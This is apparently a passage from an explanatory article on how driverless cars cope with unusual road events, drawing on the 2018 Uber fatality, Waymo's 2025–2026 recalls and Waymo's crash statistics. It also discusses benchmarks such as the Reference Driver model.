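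Assumptions about foreseeable behaviour can still help with unforeseen events. If a driver brakes hard because a drone has fallen onto the road, the braking is foreseeable even though its cause is not. But if the drone lands 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the car covers 15 metres in the half second before it begins to brake, and no following distance would have given it room to stop.

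## How have driverless cars handled unfamiliar events on public roads?

Driverless cars on public roads have failed mainly in situations engineers already knew about, such as stopped school buses, floods and closed lanes. In several cases, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Waymo's record since late 2025 is especially detailed because the company has had to explain its faults to regulators.

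### The Uber collision of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road at night, about 110 metres from the nearest junction and outside any crosswalk. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

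The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, when it was 115 metres away and travelling at 43 miles per hour. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. It did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and the software could not alert the safety driver, who was looking down. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

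Pedestrians, bicycles and dark roads are all familiar, so this was at most a new combination of them. A rule to brake for any solid object moving into the car's path would not have required the software to classify the object correctly. When the software called for braking, the car was about 25 metres away and needed about 27 metres to stop. Even then, immediate full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 12 miles per hour.

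### Waymo's recalls since December 2025

American companies report safety defects in their vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) by filing a recall. A robotaxi recall does not usually take cars off the road. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can send the cars new software, sometimes before it files the recall.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy at the time of the recall |
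|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on too early | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Narrower operational design domain, map changes |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | New software, better information about planned closures |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No driverless freeway trips |
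| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off against a police officer's signal | New software |

In its filings on school buses and construction zones, Waymo describes how the new software behaves but does not disclose whether engineers retrained a network or added a rule.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off on the other side. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

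NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) includes Waymo's explanation of one reason its cars did not always wait for stopped school buses. Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. This software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, so the car drove on to clear the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

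Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such incidents, and the company updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

Stopped school buses are a familiar sight in American cities, and the car first responded correctly. It then failed because a prediction led the planner to prioritize a reasonable aim (not blocking a bus) over a legal duty. The combination of Waymo's older planning features and its latest predictions was new. More driving logs would not necessarily have exposed the problem, since they came from human drivers or earlier software, but a closed-loop test of the new release with a stopped bus might have.

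Waymo's new software prioritizes waiting for a stopped school bus over clearing the way, but cars continued to pass stopped buses. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes, including one while a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve the problem.

The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin, including two from 12 and 14 January 2026, and has not determined their probable cause. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a January case in which a car stopped behind a bus, then drove on because a remote worker had wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, the human backup failed, and changing the car's priorities might not have helped.

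On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the December recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished updating the cars. The update may still have corrected the fault it was written for, because a car can pass a school bus for other reasons. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

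### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but continued at reduced speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

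Floods are rare events that have been recorded, and Waymo's public collection of difficult recordings includes flooded roads. The car detected the danger but responded to it wrongly. Slowing down is often a good response to an uncertain hazard, but a car that slows and keeps going in a flood can still end up in deep water. The filing does not explain why the car slowed instead of stopping.

Waymo had shown a simulated flood when it announced its world model in February, but it gave no results from training on such scenes. The San Antonio accident therefore provides no evidence about how well training on generated floods works.

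On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This measure depends on Waymo anticipating where water will collect, rather than on the car judging how deep it is.

The restrictions did not end the problem. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. By October, the company said it had fixed the fault, and it opened its San Antonio service to all customers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). A month later, floods in San Francisco left several cars stuck. The fix may still have worked, because a car that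 correctly refuses to enter deep water may also get stranded.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures.

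On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The next day, Waymo again restricted freeway driving. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone in May and that police chased it before it left the highway.

Cones and closure signs are common in collections of rare recordings, so these were rare events of a kind already recorded, though the layout at a particular site may have combined them in a new way. The filing lists two possible causes but does not match them to individual cars. Some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, and others may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. For example, a car might avoid a slow truck by moving into a lane that is empty only because it is closed.

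Road authorities had planned the Phoenix closures, so Waymo could in principle have marked them on its maps before any car arrived. That would have been simpler than improving the cars' perception.

Waymo's June remedy addressed both causes. The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher among freeway hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

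*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off work area on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents.

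These later incidents are more informative than the original ones. In his heavy-tail argument, Koopman assumed that engineers can fix an unexpected problem once they have encountered it. Waymo had encountered at least 13 incursions by the end of May and had months to work on them, but its cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

One explanation is that the fix was inadequate. Another is that lanes are closed with many different arrangements of cones, signs and vehicles, and a fix that works for some doesn't work for others. The public record isn't enough to determine which is right. It also isn't enough to determine whether incursions became rarer per freeway mile, because Waymo's fleet was growing and the company added freeway service in Austin in September.

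### The police traffic break and California's ban

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold back all traffic behind them, for instance so workers can clear the road ahead. Hogan calls it a rolling road block in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

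Traffic breaks may well appear in Waymo's logs, but this one could still have been a new combination of ordinary elements for the driving policy. Free space beside a slow vehicle is normally a chance to overtake, but here the police were keeping it clear. Waymo has not said publicly which step failed. A limit on following distance would not have prevented the attempt to overtake, since a car can pass a patrol car while keeping a safe distance from it.

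California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV said the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones where people were working, and called this "an imminent hazard to public safety." Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in the state.

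Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets on the same day. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The California ban has no fixed end date. The DMV will review it once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

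For now, the remedy for closed lanes is therefore a narrower operational design domain. Keeping cars off freeways keeps them out of closed freeway lanes, but it does not fix the underlying weakness, and city streets have closures too. *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026), from the local news site Focal News, describes a Waymo car that drove through police tape at a crash investigation in late November, days after the freeway pause.

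### An officer hidden by passing traffic

Waymo's other November recall concerns a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

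An officer directing traffic is a rare but recorded event, and the Waymo car interpreted the signal correctly. But according to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an instruction when the person who gave it was temporarily out of view. The failure was therefore in remembering the instruction, which a human driver knows still applies when a bus passes in front of the officer. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had similarly lost track of her while she was still there.

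Waymo has linked no other collision to this fault. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company began sending out new software in mid-September and finished on 6 November. Waymo filed the recall afterwards, on 19 November.

To learn that an officer's order to stop still applies when the officer is hidden, a policy would need training examples that include the time when the officer is hidden, not just isolated recordings of gestures. It would also need access to what it observed several seconds earlier, but giving a policy more history brings back the copycat problem. A simple alternative is a rule that an order to stop remains in force until an officer cancels it or remote staff release the car, though this could leave cars waiting at a junction after the officer has left.

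### Why recalls contain no unprecedented events

None of these events was unprecedented. All involved familiar things, and the most unusual were new combinations of them. An earlier Waymo recall also involved familiar things. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) mentions a fault in predicting how a towed vehicle would move. Tow trucks and cars are both common, but a towed car does not go where its wheels and the way it faces suggest.

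Recalls mostly reveal failures that can recur, because a company usually files one after it has seen a fault several times or can describe the conditions that produce it. If a drone fell in front of one car and the car reacted badly, the event might never happen again, and engineers might see no defect to report. Waymo's recall record therefore doesn't show that its cars handle unprecedented events well.

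They do provide evidence about the easier grades. Waymo has more driverless experience than any other American company, but its cars still had trouble with events that appear in its logs, so having recordings of an event evidently doesn't guarantee the right response.

### Waymo's crash statistics

Waymo also reports that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives the company's claim that, over 170 million driverless miles, it was 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians, which means about 92% fewer such crashes. Engadget quotes the same 92% reduction for crashes that cause serious injury or death, and Rivers gives a later figure of 95% for serious crashes.

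Waymo itself collects the data and publishes the comparison of its cars' crash rates with human benchmarks, which it describes as statistically comparable. The choice of benchmark matters because Waymo has an interest in the result.

Chance is unlikely to explain reductions this large. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 170 million miles would probably be enough to show even a 20% reduction in reported injuries. But at the 2013 American rate, human drivers would cause only about 1.9 deaths over that distance, so one or two more or fewer could completely change the comparison of deaths.

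Several differences between robotaxis and ordinary cars could distort the figures:

- **Empty cars.** Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Texas Public Radio that autonomous vehicles will drive about half their miles without passengers. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. This would lower a robotaxi's injury rate without making its driving any better, but it would not affect injuries to pedestrians.
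- **Roads and weather.** Robotaxi companies have concentrated on the warmer parts of the United States. Waymo's public freeway service is also recent, so most of the 170 million miles were probably on ordinary streets. A fair benchmark has to use human driving in similar places and conditions.
- **Unreported crashes.** Crashes that human drivers do not report make the human rate look too low, which works against Waymo.

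Even a substantial correction to the human benchmark would leave Waymo's cars with a large advantage. If human drivers had 100 pedestrian crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had 8, a fairer benchmark that cut the human figure to 50 would still leave Waymo's cars with 84% fewer crashes.

Kockelman expects autonomous vehicles to become better drivers than people, but adds that this will not be hard because Americans have very high crash rates. Those rates include crashes by drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car can be much safer than the average driver and still make mistakes that a sober, attentive driver would hardly ever make.

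Texas Public Radio also reports Tesla's claim that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since they started in Austin in mid-2025. That count means little without knowing how far the taxis have driven.

### How few crashes and repeated failures can both be true

Most of the failures behind the recalls do not appear in crash statistics. The 12 school-bus citations and the 11 closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026 involved no collision. Crash statistics also leave out cars that block an ambulance, as happened in the San Francisco power outage.

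The failures are also rare per mile. Waymo received the 12 citations over about seven weeks, from 25 September to 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation every 1.2 million miles. The number of illegal passes was probably higher, since police and cameras don't catch every one.

An invented example shows how little such failures can affect an average crash rate. Suppose human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has 38, or 80% fewer. Suppose the fleet also drives into closed lanes 100 times over that distance, causing two more crashes. Its total rises to 40, which is still 79% below the human rate, but its cars have driven 100 times into areas that road workers expected to be free of traffic.

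Miles are also a poor measure of how well a car handles a closed lane. A more informative measure would be the share of closed lanes that the cars entered. If Waymo's cars met 100,000 closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026 and entered 11, they failed in about 0.01% of cases. If they met 500 and entered 11, they failed in 2.2%. Waymo could calculate this share from its logs, and it would be a much better test of the June remedy than total mileage.

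Before the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally. The filing to NHTSA does not include those rates, so readers cannot tell from it whether Waymo's cars did this more often than the human drivers around them.

Few of these failures ended in a crash, perhaps because avoiding collisions and understanding a scene are partly separate abilities. Waymo told NHTSA that its sensors and its ability to detect and avoid people kept working while a car drove past a school bus. A car that has wrongly entered a construction zone can still brake for a worker it detects. Quick detection of solid objects prevents many common crashes and limits the harm when the software misjudges a scene. But it comes too late if a child runs out from directly in front of the bus, and it does not protect against deep water.

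Regulators have another reason to look beyond the average, which is that driverless cars share software. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, other drivers may still read it correctly, but seven Waymo cars made similar errors on one day in May. A fault in one release can reach thousands of cars within weeks, as the school-bus fault did, and it can be fixed as quickly if the engineers have found the right cause.

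Waymo's statistics estimate how often the cars crash over all their driving. In imposing its ban, the DMV considered whether a known and repeated failure was exposing road workers to danger, which could be true even of a fleet with very few crashes.

### The Reference Driver

If the average human driver is too low a standard, a developer can compare its car with a careful driver instead. Waymo described such a standard, the Reference Driver (ReD), in *Nature Communications* in 2026. ReD is a computer model of how a careful human responds to surprise. Dent (2026), in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, reports that the company likened it to a behavioural crash dummy. Engineers can use ReD's responses as a standard for comparing how cars behave before a collision, much as they use an ordinary crash dummy to compare the protection that cars offer.

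This comparison suits rare events mainly because it does not need millions of miles of driving. A tester can recreate one dangerous moment in a simulator, put the reference driver model in the car's place, and check which one avoids the collision or hits at a lower speed. The same test could work for an event that has happened only once, if the model responds realistically. This is hard to confirm for the strangest events because there are few recordings of people responding to them.

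A collision in January 2026 shows why it is useful to compare driverless cars with attentive human drivers. Near a school in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's statement in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the car braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before contact. The company said that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a significantly higher speed.

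The result of comparing a driverless car with a human driver depends on whether the comparison starts when the hazard appears or earlier, when the driver could have slowed down. In a hypothetical case, a child appears 6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 miles per hour. A computer that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared hits the child at about 5 miles per hour. A human who takes 1 second to respond hits the child at 17 miles per hour. If the human had already slowed to 10 miles per hour because children were nearby, the same response time and braking would stop the car just short of the child.

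A benchmark would favour the computer if both drivers started at 17 miles per hour, but not if the careful human could choose a speed beforehand, in which case it would favour the human. According to HeadTopics, NHTSA's investigation of the Santa Monica collision concerns this earlier stage, and asks whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time.

A model of responses to sudden danger is also less useful for assessing the failures behind Waymo's recalls, because a driver does not need to react quickly to a row of cones or a stopped school bus. For these situations, the benchmark would need to represent what a careful person understands about the scene, such as that an officer's order still applies when a passing truck blocks the view of the officer.
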